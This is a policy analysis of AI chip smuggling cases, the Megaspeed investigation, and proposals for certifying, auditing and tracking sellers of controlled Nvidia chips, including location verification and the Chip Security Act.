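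A basic identity check should have led a seller to reject Janford. An estate agency has no obvious use for 400 AI chips, and a seller could have looked for a property listing, an office with enough power or a customer for computing services. This would have taken an hour before the first sale in 2024. But such a check works only if the seller is honest, and Raymond was allegedly part of the conspiracy and already knew the customer was fake.

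Raymond's supplier was then the last honest company in the chain. Under the chain rule, it would have checked Raymond's certificate, but it would not have learned of Janford unless BIS required it to repeat the end-user check. A transfer report would have been more useful, because Raymond would have had to name Janford to BIS, invent another customer or file nothing. An official could have noticed that Janford was an estate agency, and an inspector could have found an invented customer or a missing report by comparing Raymond's purchases with his reports.

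The orders could also have been too small to trigger full checks, which would start at 100 chips. The 50 H200 chips fall below that threshold, and so would the ten supercomputers if each had eight chips, for a total of 80.

### An order for 750 servers that failed

In another case, the sellers' checks worked. Prosecutors allege that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English began planning in May 2023 to send servers to China through Thailand. That October, English ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, from a California hardware company for about $170 million, supposedly for a Thai business. He signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 paid more than $20 million towards them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

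The seller became suspicious when English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to an email discussion of the compliance review. It pointed out that Zheng's company was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai business was on the thread. In February, the chipmaker tried to verify the end user in Thailand but could not, and the sale did not go ahead.

The seller was probably Super Micro. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* matched a model number on the redacted purchase order to one of its servers. Prosecutors have not accused the company of wrongdoing in that case. If CRN is right, the same company's checks stopped a $170 million order from outsiders but allegedly failed to stop far larger orders that two of its own managers supported.

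The chip maker tried to reach the end user, and this check worked even though English had signed the certificate the seller asked for. Certification would require the same kind of independent check for every large order. The case was partly luck, since a more careful smuggler would not have copied a man with a Chinese company into the emails, but the chip maker's check did not depend on that mistake.

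The alleged scheme continued after the first order failed. In April 2024, English asked the same seller for another 500 servers on behalf of a second Thai business and signed a new end-user certificate. That deal also failed. Under certification, the seller would have reported its first refusal to BIS, with the names of all three men, by about February 2024, about two years before the defendants were arrested in March 2026. A seller that had not handled the first order would have needed that report more, because it would have seen only a new Thai company with a signed certificate.

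All three are presumed innocent, but prosecutors quote some damaging messages. When Kelly mentioned that a seller wanted more details about the company and its customers, English allegedly replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier. Zheng allegedly told Kelly not to mention China in a message to possible partners.

### The charges against Greg Lui

Lui was indicted on three counts involving more than $300 million of servers. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he smuggled them to China using false paperwork and routes through third countries. An FBI official alleges that he sold the technology to the Chinese government. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* adds that the servers contained controlled Nvidia components.

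At $400,000 per server, $300 million would buy 750 servers containing 6,000 chips. A certified supplier would have had to ask whether Lui's company was large enough to sell that many, and a server maker could have been required to verify the end user before shipping an order of that size. If Lui had split the purchase into small orders from different suppliers, only BIS's combined records would have revealed the total. If he had named a real foreign company that was willing to vouch for him, the checks before the sale might have found nothing, leaving the visit after delivery as the only remaining check.

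### The cases and the duties compared

The five cases total about $3.1 billion in completed and attempted sales, and the Super Micro case accounts for roughly 80% of that. The cases are a poor sample of all smuggling because they include only schemes that investigators found. But Super Micro's large share is a reason for BIS to put as much effort into the independence of large sellers' compliance staff as into small resellers' identity checks.

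| Case | Status in December 2026 | Duty most likely to expose it, and when | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro: about $2.5 billion of servers sold to Company-1 | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang and Shao are fugitives | Report to BIS at the first compliance hold; check within a month that servers are running | Orders that insiders approve before anyone places a hold |
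| Hao Global: over 7,000 chips, $160 million | Hsu and company pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty | Reseller's application for a certificate; contact with the end user before the October 2024 sale | Relabelled goods with false customs descriptions |
| Janford Realtor: 400 A100s exported, two more exports stopped | One Tampa defendant pleaded guilty; charges announced against three others | Basic identity check before the first sale; transfer report after it | Sales by a reseller that is part of the scheme |
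| Zheng, Kelly and English: 750 servers ordered, $170 million | Charged; sale not completed | End-user check, which worked in February 2024; refusal report straight afterwards | A new front company with no visible link to the three men |
| Lui: over $300 million of servers | Charged | Server maker's own end-user check before shipping; combined sales records | A real foreign company that vouches for the order |

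## Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer suspected of diversion

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars of equipment containing Nvidia chips. US officials suspect some of it went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it. The case is a harder test of customer checks than an estate agency ordering chips, because Megaspeed was a real business that Nvidia knew by name.

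### Who controlled the company and what it bought

Megaspeed split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, according to TBPN Digest's *Singaporean firm Mega Speed scrutinized by US officials* (2025), a summary of press coverage. Officially, the man behind Megaspeed was Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, could not find out where he was. When they went to the address of Monster Investment, a company he owns, they found a co-working space whose receptionist had no record of the company.

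A seller that relied on company records could easily have missed another person who controlled Megaspeed, Alice Huang. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), describes Huang, a Hong Kong resident, as the company's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers at the time. The US indictment of December 2026 mentions an "Owner-1" of Megaspeed, and The Straits Times reports that a person familiar with the matter identified Owner-1 as Huang.

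From June 2024 to February 2026, Megaspeed spent at least $4.8 billion on Nvidia-based equipment, according to trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). Press reports in October 2025 had put the figure at nearly $2 billion. At the $400,000 per server assumed in earlier examples, $4.8 billion would buy 12,000 servers, which would need about 120 megawatts before cooling. The actual number of servers is probably lower, because newer systems cost more.

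It is unclear how much of this Nvidia sold directly. US investigators asked Nvidia for records of both direct and indirect sales. Super Micro also supplied Megaspeed with servers until it blocked the company in February 2025.

Many of the chips were supposed to be in Malaysia. Megaspeed's affiliate there, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centres and brings in its own servers, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026). Malaysia requires a permit to re-export American AI chips but not to import them. Its trade ministry has visited the data centres but says the visits were routine and did not clear the company.

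### Two investigations of the same company

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that US authorities sought records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). If that request went to Nvidia, the company had a warning about six months before it stopped selling to Megaspeed.

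In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service opened their own investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about server purchases. The next month, the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said that the server inquiry had started with a tip-off and that the United States had made no request, according to his ministry's *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*.

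In May 2025, BIS asked Nvidia for a broad set of sales records. On 24 June, BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. Singapore's government says it did not know of American interest in the company until then, four months after its own investigation began. Singaporean police questioned her the same day and impounded her passport.

The Singapore investigation shows how hard it is to track servers across borders. The companies under investigation had bought the servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police needed records from the country of origin and the destination to find out whether the servers had then left Malaysia. Singapore says that Super Micro gave only limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI for help with the company produced little.

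In February 2026, the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. However, they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They warned her, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. A seller's compliance officer, who lacks police powers such as impounding passports, would have found it even harder to get an honest answer about her role. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

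### What Nvidia and Super Micro did

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has attributed this to Megaspeed's refusal to open some boxes, according to Fortune coverage linked in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that refusing to open boxes is a good reason to stop supplying a cloud company.

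Jensen Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips. Nvidia evidently stopped selling to Megaspeed because of unresolved doubts, the same standard the appeals court applied to suspicious drug orders in the Masters case. But Nvidia stopped only after BIS had asked for its records, so it is hard to tell whether it would have done so in June without government pressure.

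Super Micro's compliance staff had acted about four months earlier. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the indictment, the broker Willy Sun then allegedly told Wally Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder awaiting trial, that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass the compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company on behalf of Shuwei Shao, the Chinese businessman charged in December. He allegedly wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

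In July 2025, after Nvidia had also stopped selling to Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to quickly order 256 more servers, which would have cost about $102 million at the assumed price. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, Super Micro's staff judged the customer correctly, but one of the company's leaders bypassed them.

The trade records of Megaspeed's purchases run until February 2026, eight months after Nvidia's decision. They do not show how much of the $4.8 billion arrived in those eight months, and some deliveries may have filled earlier orders. Still, a private "no sell" list binds only the company that keeps it, so other sellers could lawfully supply Megaspeed where no licence was needed, as long as they did not know of a diversion.

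### From the criminal investigation to the Entity List

After the June 2025 check, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation, which the government publicly confirmed on 16 November 2026. A week later, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS will review applications for licences to supply the seven companies under a presumption of denial.

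The listing came 17 months after BIS agents visited Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four departments had wanted Megaspeed listed for months but that "commerce has the pen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Senator Pete Ricketts, who had pressed for the listing, said the Commerce Department still had to explain the delay.

Concern about alerting suspects can explain only part of the wait, because Megaspeed knew it was under suspicion after its chief executive met BIS agents in June 2025. Prosecutors may have had more reason to keep Shao and others unaware.

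The indictment of Shao, unsealed on 8 December 2026, is much more specific than the Entity List rule. The US Department of Justice alleges that he and the others diverted servers for Megaspeed customers, some of whom had ties to the Chinese military.

### Megaspeed's defence and its census of chips

Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and takes its export-control obligations seriously. In November 2026, it said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance practices, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

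Part of Megaspeed's business could have been legal even if its customers were Chinese, because US rules did not generally restrict remote access until November 2026. Chinese customers and money were therefore reasons to ask questions, but they did not prove that any hardware had been diverted.

A census could resolve much of the uncertainty if Megaspeed lets the right people check it. The law firm would need serial numbers from Nvidia and the server makers, because Megaspeed's own list could leave out the missing machines. It would also need to see the servers running, to rule out replicas. Even a complete count in late 2026 might not show where each chip had been before then. Because Megaspeed is paying for the work, BIS would have good reason to repeat part of the count with its own inspectors.

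### The alleged limits on Commerce investigators

The New York Times reported, based on unnamed officials, that Teter contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). YAC News, which draws on several news reports, adds that Teter had called Kessler earlier. Weeks after that call, someone at the department allegedly told investigators to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, a political appointee. Investigators were also allegedly ordered not to name Megaspeed in external communications.

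A BIS spokesman replied that the agency conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". A Commerce official said Kessler had told the agents to do the same and had not directed them to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia said Teter had contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments.

The order of events does not prove that the call led to the restriction, or that the restriction slowed the case. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, puts the two events together. But *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department's request. That is a more ordinary reason, since agencies often stop a civil inquiry when prosecutors take over.

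The allegation matters for certification even if every official acted properly. BIS would be certifying Nvidia while investigating Nvidia's customers, and Nvidia's lawyers can reach the head of the agency by phone, which a small reseller's lawyers probably can't do. BIS could reduce the problem by having career staff decide on certificates, recording every contact between a seller and senior officials, and requiring a written reason whenever a political appointee restricts an investigation.

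### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

In his written testimony of 3 December 2026, five days before the indictment, Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He acknowledged that recent reports had raised further questions and promised that Nvidia would investigate and cooperate with the government.

He also argued under oath that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from a "customer's customer's customer". This fits the alleged orders through Super Micro well, since Nvidia sold chips to Super Micro, which sold servers to an intermediary that was allegedly buying for Megaspeed. But it does not explain how Nvidia vetted Megaspeed itself, which Nvidia knew by name and was able to put on a list.

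Six months earlier, Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Teter and the head of the board's audit committee to ask about Nvidia's export-control compliance and question the accuracy of its public statements about diversion, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026). Nvidia has since delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export-control violations and reviews its disclosures, according to The Straits Times.

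Huang told the committee that Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board has set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. He said the chief security officer will now report directly to him. These posts could help Nvidia notice a suspicious customer sooner, particularly if the intelligence team looks into owners and their connections as well as the paperwork. But the changes are voluntary, and Nvidia could reverse them when attention moves elsewhere.

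Congress may take further action. After the hearing, the House added three export-control bills, including the Chip Security Act, to its final version of the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

### Conflicts of interest in vetting

Jensen Huang has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. He told senators that the affair continued after Nvidia had stopped shipping to Megaspeed and after he learned that Singapore had detained her, as Oreskovic reports. Some US officials believe she was connected to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy, gave her no confidential information and was never given a briefing by the US government warning him about her.

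The indictment does not accuse Huang or Nvidia of taking part in the scheme, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law. Nvidia also dropped Megaspeed during the relationship, which suggests its staff could act against the customer. But an employee who knew of the relationship would have had reason to hesitate before recommending that decision, even if Huang never mentioned the subject. Outsiders cannot tell whether Nvidia would otherwise have dropped Megaspeed sooner.

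A certified seller should have to disclose any personal or financial tie between its senior staff and a customer's owners or executives. Neither anyone with such a tie nor anyone who reports to them should take part in vetting that customer. If the chief executive has the tie, this rules out nearly the whole company, so independent directors or BIS have to decide. Nvidia's new board committee could make that decision if its members are independent of Huang, but the chief security officer could not, because that officer now reports to him.

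A more common conflict is financial. In April 2025, Liaw allegedly thanked Shao for "bringing big business". A large customer affects the salesperson's bonus, the manager's targets and the company's forecasts, and the people responsible for those sales may all be consulted before a compliance officer refuses an order. Megaspeed's purchases equaled about 2% of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue, although they were spread over 21 months and part of the money went to server makers. Nvidia could afford to lose that much, but a smaller server maker would find it harder to give up such a customer.

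### What a certifier would have seen, and when

When Megaspeed placed its first large orders, a certifier would have seen a new cloud company with Chinese origins whose owner on paper did not control it alone. That would have justified full checks but probably not a refusal, since many honest companies are new and have complicated ownership. The seller should have interviewed everyone who controlled the company and asked who had financed it. If the real parent company was headquartered in China, the strongest chips would have needed a licence.

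The size of the orders would have been the next evidence. At the assumed price, Megaspeed bought an average of about 570 servers a month, which would have added nearly six megawatts of power demand each month, not counting cooling. With a single record of all sales, BIS could have compared that demand with the power Speedmatrix had reserved in Malaysia. A large shortfall would have been a reason to send inspectors. Even if Speedmatrix had reserved enough power, Megaspeed could have moved some servers later, so inspectors would have needed to return.

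By late February 2025, Super Micro would have reported its hold on Megaspeed to BIS, about four months before Nvidia stopped selling to the company and 21 months before the Entity List rule. BIS could then have told every certified seller to hold Megaspeed's orders while it investigated. The alleged order through the Japanese company would have been harder to catch because it was not in Megaspeed's name. But under the chain rule, the Japanese company would have needed a reseller's certificate or proof that it could run more than 1,000 servers itself, which takes more than ten megawatts of power.

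However, BIS already suspected Megaspeed in 2024, and more reports would not have helped if officials had taken as long to act on them. Certification would therefore need a deadline for the agency as well as duties for sellers. For example, once BIS opened an investigation into a buyer, it could have 30 days to decide whether certified sellers may keep supplying that buyer. If prosecutors wanted sales to continue so that they could follow the chips, a named official should have to approve the sales in writing.

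Nvidia and Super Micro both eventually refused to deal with Megaspeed, so sellers can sometimes recognise a bad risk among their largest customers. This doesn't mean they should have the final say in approving them, because mistakenly approving a customer this large could lead to the permanent loss of thousands of chips. BIS could verify the few buyers that spend more than, say, $1 billion a year, and leave sellers to check the rest. Sellers could still refuse any customer, since a mistaken refusal would only lose them a sale.

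## How a certified seller could be audited

If certified sellers vet most buyers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to check whether they do it properly. Written procedures are poor evidence, as the TD Bank, Masters and McKesson cases showed. An auditor can instead read customer files, pose as a customer, visit the sites where the chips are supposed to be, or compare the seller's records with other companies' records and with signals from the chips.

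### Reading the files

In a file review, the auditor checks the records of individual sales for the evidence that the seller had to collect, such as proof of who owns the buyer. A file is deficient if any of this evidence is missing. A large distributor has too many files for anyone to read them all, but a random sample quickly reveals a common fault. If 2% of the files are deficient and the auditor checks 150 at random, the chance that all 150 are sound is 0.98^150, or about 5%. The auditor then has about a 95% chance of finding at least one deficient file.

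If all 150 sampled files are sound, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of all files are deficient. A distributor with 5,000 files could still have nearly 100 deficient ones.

Random samples are much worse at finding a single smuggler. If one of a seller's 500 customers is a front company, a random sample of 50 customer files has only a 10% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of including it, the auditor would have to read 475 files.

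The auditor can do better than a random sample by reading more files from risky customers. Suppose the auditor scores all 500 customers for warning signs and puts 50 in a high-risk group, and there is an 80% chance that the front company is in that group. The auditor then reads 40 high-risk files and ten of the other 450. The chance of opening the front company's file is 0.8 × 40/50 plus 0.2 × 10/450, or about 64%. If the scores were worthless, so that the front company was no more likely than any other customer to be in the high-risk group, the chance would be 10%, the same as for a random sample of 50 files.

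If smugglers learned how the scoring works, a front company could stay out of the high-risk group and face only a 2% chance of review. BIS should keep the scoring secret, change it from time to time and always include some files chosen at random. It should also ignore warning signs that fit almost everyone, such as having bought no advanced chips before October 2022.

The seller should not supply the list of orders from which the auditor draws a sample. Masters' employees deleted some of the orders that their program had held, so a list of the remaining orders would have made the company look more compliant than it was. An auditor could build the list from the supplier's sales to the reseller and from shipping records. The list should include orders that the seller refused or that it held and later released, because those show how staff behave when they have doubts. If a reseller makes only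 20 sales a year, the auditor can read every file instead of sampling.

Even a complete file proves only that the seller collected the documents, some of which may be forged. The auditor should therefore repeat some of the checks from scratch. If the auditor recognises a front company's file as false only half the time, the 64% chance of finding the company falls to 32%.

### Posing as a customer

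A covert purchase test is an audit in which investigators pose as customers to see whether a seller applies its checks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) ran a series of these tests in 2008 and 2009. *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (Kutz, 2009) describes how investigators invented a company, gave it a website and rented mailboxes as its business addresses. They then approached US manufacturers and distributors of goods with military uses.

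The investigators tried to get 12 kinds of item. They bought ten, borrowed one and confirmed that they could have bought the last, an oscilloscope that cost more than they wanted to spend. The purchases included a high-voltage switch that can detonate a nuclear weapon ($735), a sensor suitable for smart bombs ($2,766) and a chip used to steer guided missiles ($3,146). The ten purchases cost about $14,300 altogether. The investigators also got a price for up to 100 more of the high-voltage switches.

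None of these sellers had a legal duty to check a buyer inside the United States, so the results do not show that they broke the law. The orders were also much smaller than a multimillion-dollar server order, which would attract more attention.

The most useful findings for certification concern sellers that had checks of their own:

- A distributor of flag patches that are visible only through night-vision equipment said on its website that it checked military identification, but it did not ask the investigator for any.
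- A seller of body armour accepted a fake military identity card. It noticed that the billing and delivery addresses differed, but only phoned the credit card company to confirm that the card was valid.
- The seller of a computer for F-16 engines searched public records for the invented buyer and saw nothing suspicious.
- The manufacturer of the missile-steering chip trained its staff on export rules and hired consultants. It accepted a false statement about the end user.

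An auditor who read these companies' policies might have been satisfied with them. Only the covert test showed how little the checks achieved.

One distributor's rules allowed it to sell night-vision devices only to the military and police. The investigators got around this by signing a dealer agreement, which would have let them buy the devices in large numbers. A fake reseller with a BIS certificate would have the same advantage under the chain rule, so BIS should also test its own approval process by having investigators apply for certificates.

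GAO had already tested a licensing agency this way in 2007, when its investigators obtained a licence for radioactive materials from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the name of a fake company. The commission issued the licence in about a month without visiting the company. After they altered the licence to remove its quantity limit, suppliers agreed to sell to them. The investigators withdrew a similar application in Maryland after state officials said they would inspect the premises. BIS could guard against fake companies and altered certificates by visiting every new applicant and making sellers look up certificates in its register instead of accepting a copy.

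To test a chip seller, investigators could create a cloud company with a fault that the required checks should reveal, and have it order chips. For example, its data centre might have no record of it, or its deposit might come from an unexplained firm in Hong Kong. The seller passes if it finds the fault, refuses the order and reports it. The investigators can withdraw before any money changes hands. They should not make the company so convincing that even a careful seller would approve it, because approval would then not show whether the seller had done its checks.

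A single test is weak evidence, because a seller whose staff skip a check half the time still has a 50% chance of passing. Given four tests, that seller has only about a 6% chance of passing all four. BIS could also send the same test inquiry to many sellers and compare the results, as in the shell-company experiment.

Covert tests work poorly against a seller that is helping smugglers, because it can reject every stranger and still supply its partners. A test of Super Micro's compliance staff might not have revealed that two managers were allegedly removing the holds the staff had placed. Investigators could test for this by asking a sales executive to help get an order past the compliance department and seeing whether the executive reports the request.

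GAO's investigators also mailed dummy versions of some items to a country known as a transit point for smuggled technology. US customs did not inspect the boxes. According to Kutz, officials from several agencies said they had no practical way to identify and search every such package. The government therefore has its best chance of stopping the goods at the point of sale, where a seller that fails a covert test has let them through.

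### Visiting the chips

An end-use check can expose a forged lease or an empty office that a file review may miss. But the dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that the inspector has to do more than count boxes and read labels.

An inspector should arrive with a list of serial numbers from the server maker, choose some at random and ask to see those machines running. The inspector can then read the chips' identities electronically and compare them with the list. In the Johor example, the buyer secretly shipped 24 of its 64 servers to Shenzhen. Asking to see five randomly chosen servers would reveal the diversion about 91% of the time. If only one server were missing, the same test would find it 8% of the time, and the inspector would have to check all 64 to be sure of finding it.

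A visit shows only where the chips are that day. A buyer who expects an inspection may be able to borrow servers or bring some back. A buyer who knows that the next visit is a year away can ship the chips out the morning after an inspection. Rehman (2026) therefore argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections must be random or at very short notice. The alleged preparation of dummies before a government inspection supports this argument. Sellers could write a right to unannounced visits into their contracts. If a buyer then refused a visit, BIS could at least stop further sales while it investigated.

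BIS could not visit every site with its present resources. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan 2025) describes the agency as badly underfunded. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal 2024 to cover licensing, enforcement and all its other work, across all kinds of goods.

The number of inspectors BIS would need depends on how many sites it visits. Nvidia's annual revenue is equivalent to about 8,400 orders of the Johor size. If a team of two can inspect 45 sites a year, visiting once for each order would take 187 teams, or 374 inspectors. Visiting a random 5% would take 420 visits and ten teams. It would be more practical for sellers to confirm delivery of every large order, and for BIS to revisit a sample and all of the largest buyers.

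### One record of every chip

An auditor can check a seller's accounts against those of the companies it buys from and sells to. If BIS kept a central record of serial numbers, it could make the same comparison across the whole trade.

Suppose a chip designer's contractors report that they made 10,000 chips. The designer reports that it scrapped 150, kept 50 in stock and sold 9,800 to server makers, so all 10,000 are accounted for. The server makers report that they put 9,600 chips into 1,200 servers and kept 200. Resellers report selling all 1,200 servers to named buyers. But when BIS asks the buyers to confirm where the chips are, they confirm only 9,408. The other 192 chips were in 24 servers, and BIS uses their serial numbers to trace them to one buyer in Johor and the reseller that supplied it.

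The comparison also works when a seller lies. A reseller that reports 40 servers when its supplier reports delivering 64 has to explain the other 24. If two sites report the same serial number, at least one of the reports is wrong. The record would need to be up to date, unlike the DEA's ARCOS database, which often took a year to become complete.

A central record has two main weak points. A company could report working chips as scrapped and sell them secretly, so auditors would need proof of destruction. A buyer could also keep reporting that its chips were in Johor after shipping them elsewhere, and BIS would need a visit or a technical check to find out.

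### Asking the chip where it is

Location verification is a way to check roughly where a chip is. In the main proposal, as Mulligan explains, trusted computers called landmarks send messages to the chip and measure how long it takes to reply. The proposal does not use satellite navigation, because people can fake the signals and a data centre's walls often block them.

The method works because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal has to go there and back, a chip whose reply arrives after *t* milliseconds can be no more than about 100 × *t* kilometres away. A chip in Johor might answer a landmark in Singapore in two milliseconds, which places it within 200 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Replies to several landmarks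 narrow the area further. Earlier research found that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and operators could rent servers to act as landmarks.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up. If the chip in Johor waited 40 milliseconds, its reply would show only that it was within 4,000 kilometres of the landmark. The chip might still be in Johor, but the reply would no longer prove it. The method is also approximate, so it works less well near a border, as in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from China.

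The landmark also has to verify which chip is replying, so each chip signs its reply with a secret digital key stored inside it. If smugglers could extract the key, they could ship the chip to Shenzhen and leave an ordinary computer in Johor to reply in its place. James Petrie, a specialist in computer security, told Mulligan that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and very difficult to remove, though a determined group with highly specialised tools might try.

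rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal by Tao Burga, argues that extracting keys and faking precisely timed replies for thousands of chips might be feasible only for groups with a hostile state's support. Burga would make chip companies prove that their security features work, for instance by hiring independent evaluators and paying outsiders to find flaws. This is a sensible condition, because the agency lacks the staff to do all the testing itself.

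Disconnecting the chip is much easier. A disconnected chip doesn't report its location, but BIS can treat the missing reports as a reason to investigate. Chips whose owners follow the rules also stop reporting during repairs and network failures. If 1% of a million chips weren't reporting on an ordinary day, BIS would have 10,000 to consider. It would do better to look for groups, such as 192 chips from one site that stopped reporting in the same week and didn't resume.

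BIS could use the same data to choose which sellers to audit. If 15% of the chips one reseller sold were silent, compared with 1% for similar resellers, BIS would have good reason to look closely at that reseller's customer files.

The method does not reveal who is using a chip, so an auditor would still have to examine the data centre's tenants.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a product that can produce some of this information. Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The tool could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Nvidia confirmed this capability to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

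The tool's value as audit evidence depends on who runs it and who receives its data. A customer that monitors its own chips has no reason to tell the seller that it has moved them. Certification could require buyers to keep the tool running and share its location data with the seller or BIS. An auditor would also need to know whether a customer could alter the data before sending it.

In March 2026, Nvidia's industry group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

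Mulligan reported in May 2025 that Nvidia had publicly accepted that a system for sending limited data, including location, was technically feasible. Petrie thought it would take only an update to the chips' built-in software, so there is little reason to doubt that Nvidia could build such a system. It is less certain how well the system would resist a serious attack, and, as the association points out, nobody has tested it on this scale.

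### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make exporters use some method of detecting diverted chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version six days later. A House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

Lawmakers then put the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December 2026 and that the House could vote that week. The bill is more than 4,000 pages long and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. On 9 December, The Business Times reported that Congress was on course to pass the export controls within days.

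The act has become more flexible over time. The version of August 2025, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), required every exported chip to have a mechanism that permitted location verification. The most detailed later version is an amendment to the defence bill from June 2026, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, although the final bill may differ from it. Under the amendment, the Commerce Secretary could accept any of these methods:

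- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements by a US company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location verification through a trusted landmark server
- another method, or a combination, that gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips to a forbidden destination

Rehman compares the text of May 2025 with the one that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Together with the later amendment, they show how the requirements have loosened:

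| Version | What exported chips need | Deadline | Reports to BIS when a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Location verification | 180 days | Required |
| March 2026 | One of several methods | One year | Required |
| June 2026 | One of several methods | One year | Optional |

The last change matters most for auditing. If nobody had to tell BIS when a chip stopped confirming its location, only the seller or buyer might know, and either might prefer not to report it. BIS would have to require the reports in its own rule, which the amendment allows.

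The amendment would also let the Secretary keep a record of every covered chip's location and current end user, and require designers, manufacturers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. This is most of the central record described above, but it too is optional. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, and it would have to be for certification, because auditors need it to check a seller's accounts.

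The act's requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, where Hao Global bought its chips and the Florida group allegedly got theirs. A smuggler could buy servers in California and export them under a false description before anyone had to install a tracking method. This is a large gap, and a certification scheme that covered domestic sales would fill it.

Other limits in the amendment protect chip companies and their customers. The Secretary could not use the amendment to demand a "kill switch" or any feature that stops a chip from working in the wrong country, and could not require hardware changes for location verification. The Secretary could also, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis, waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

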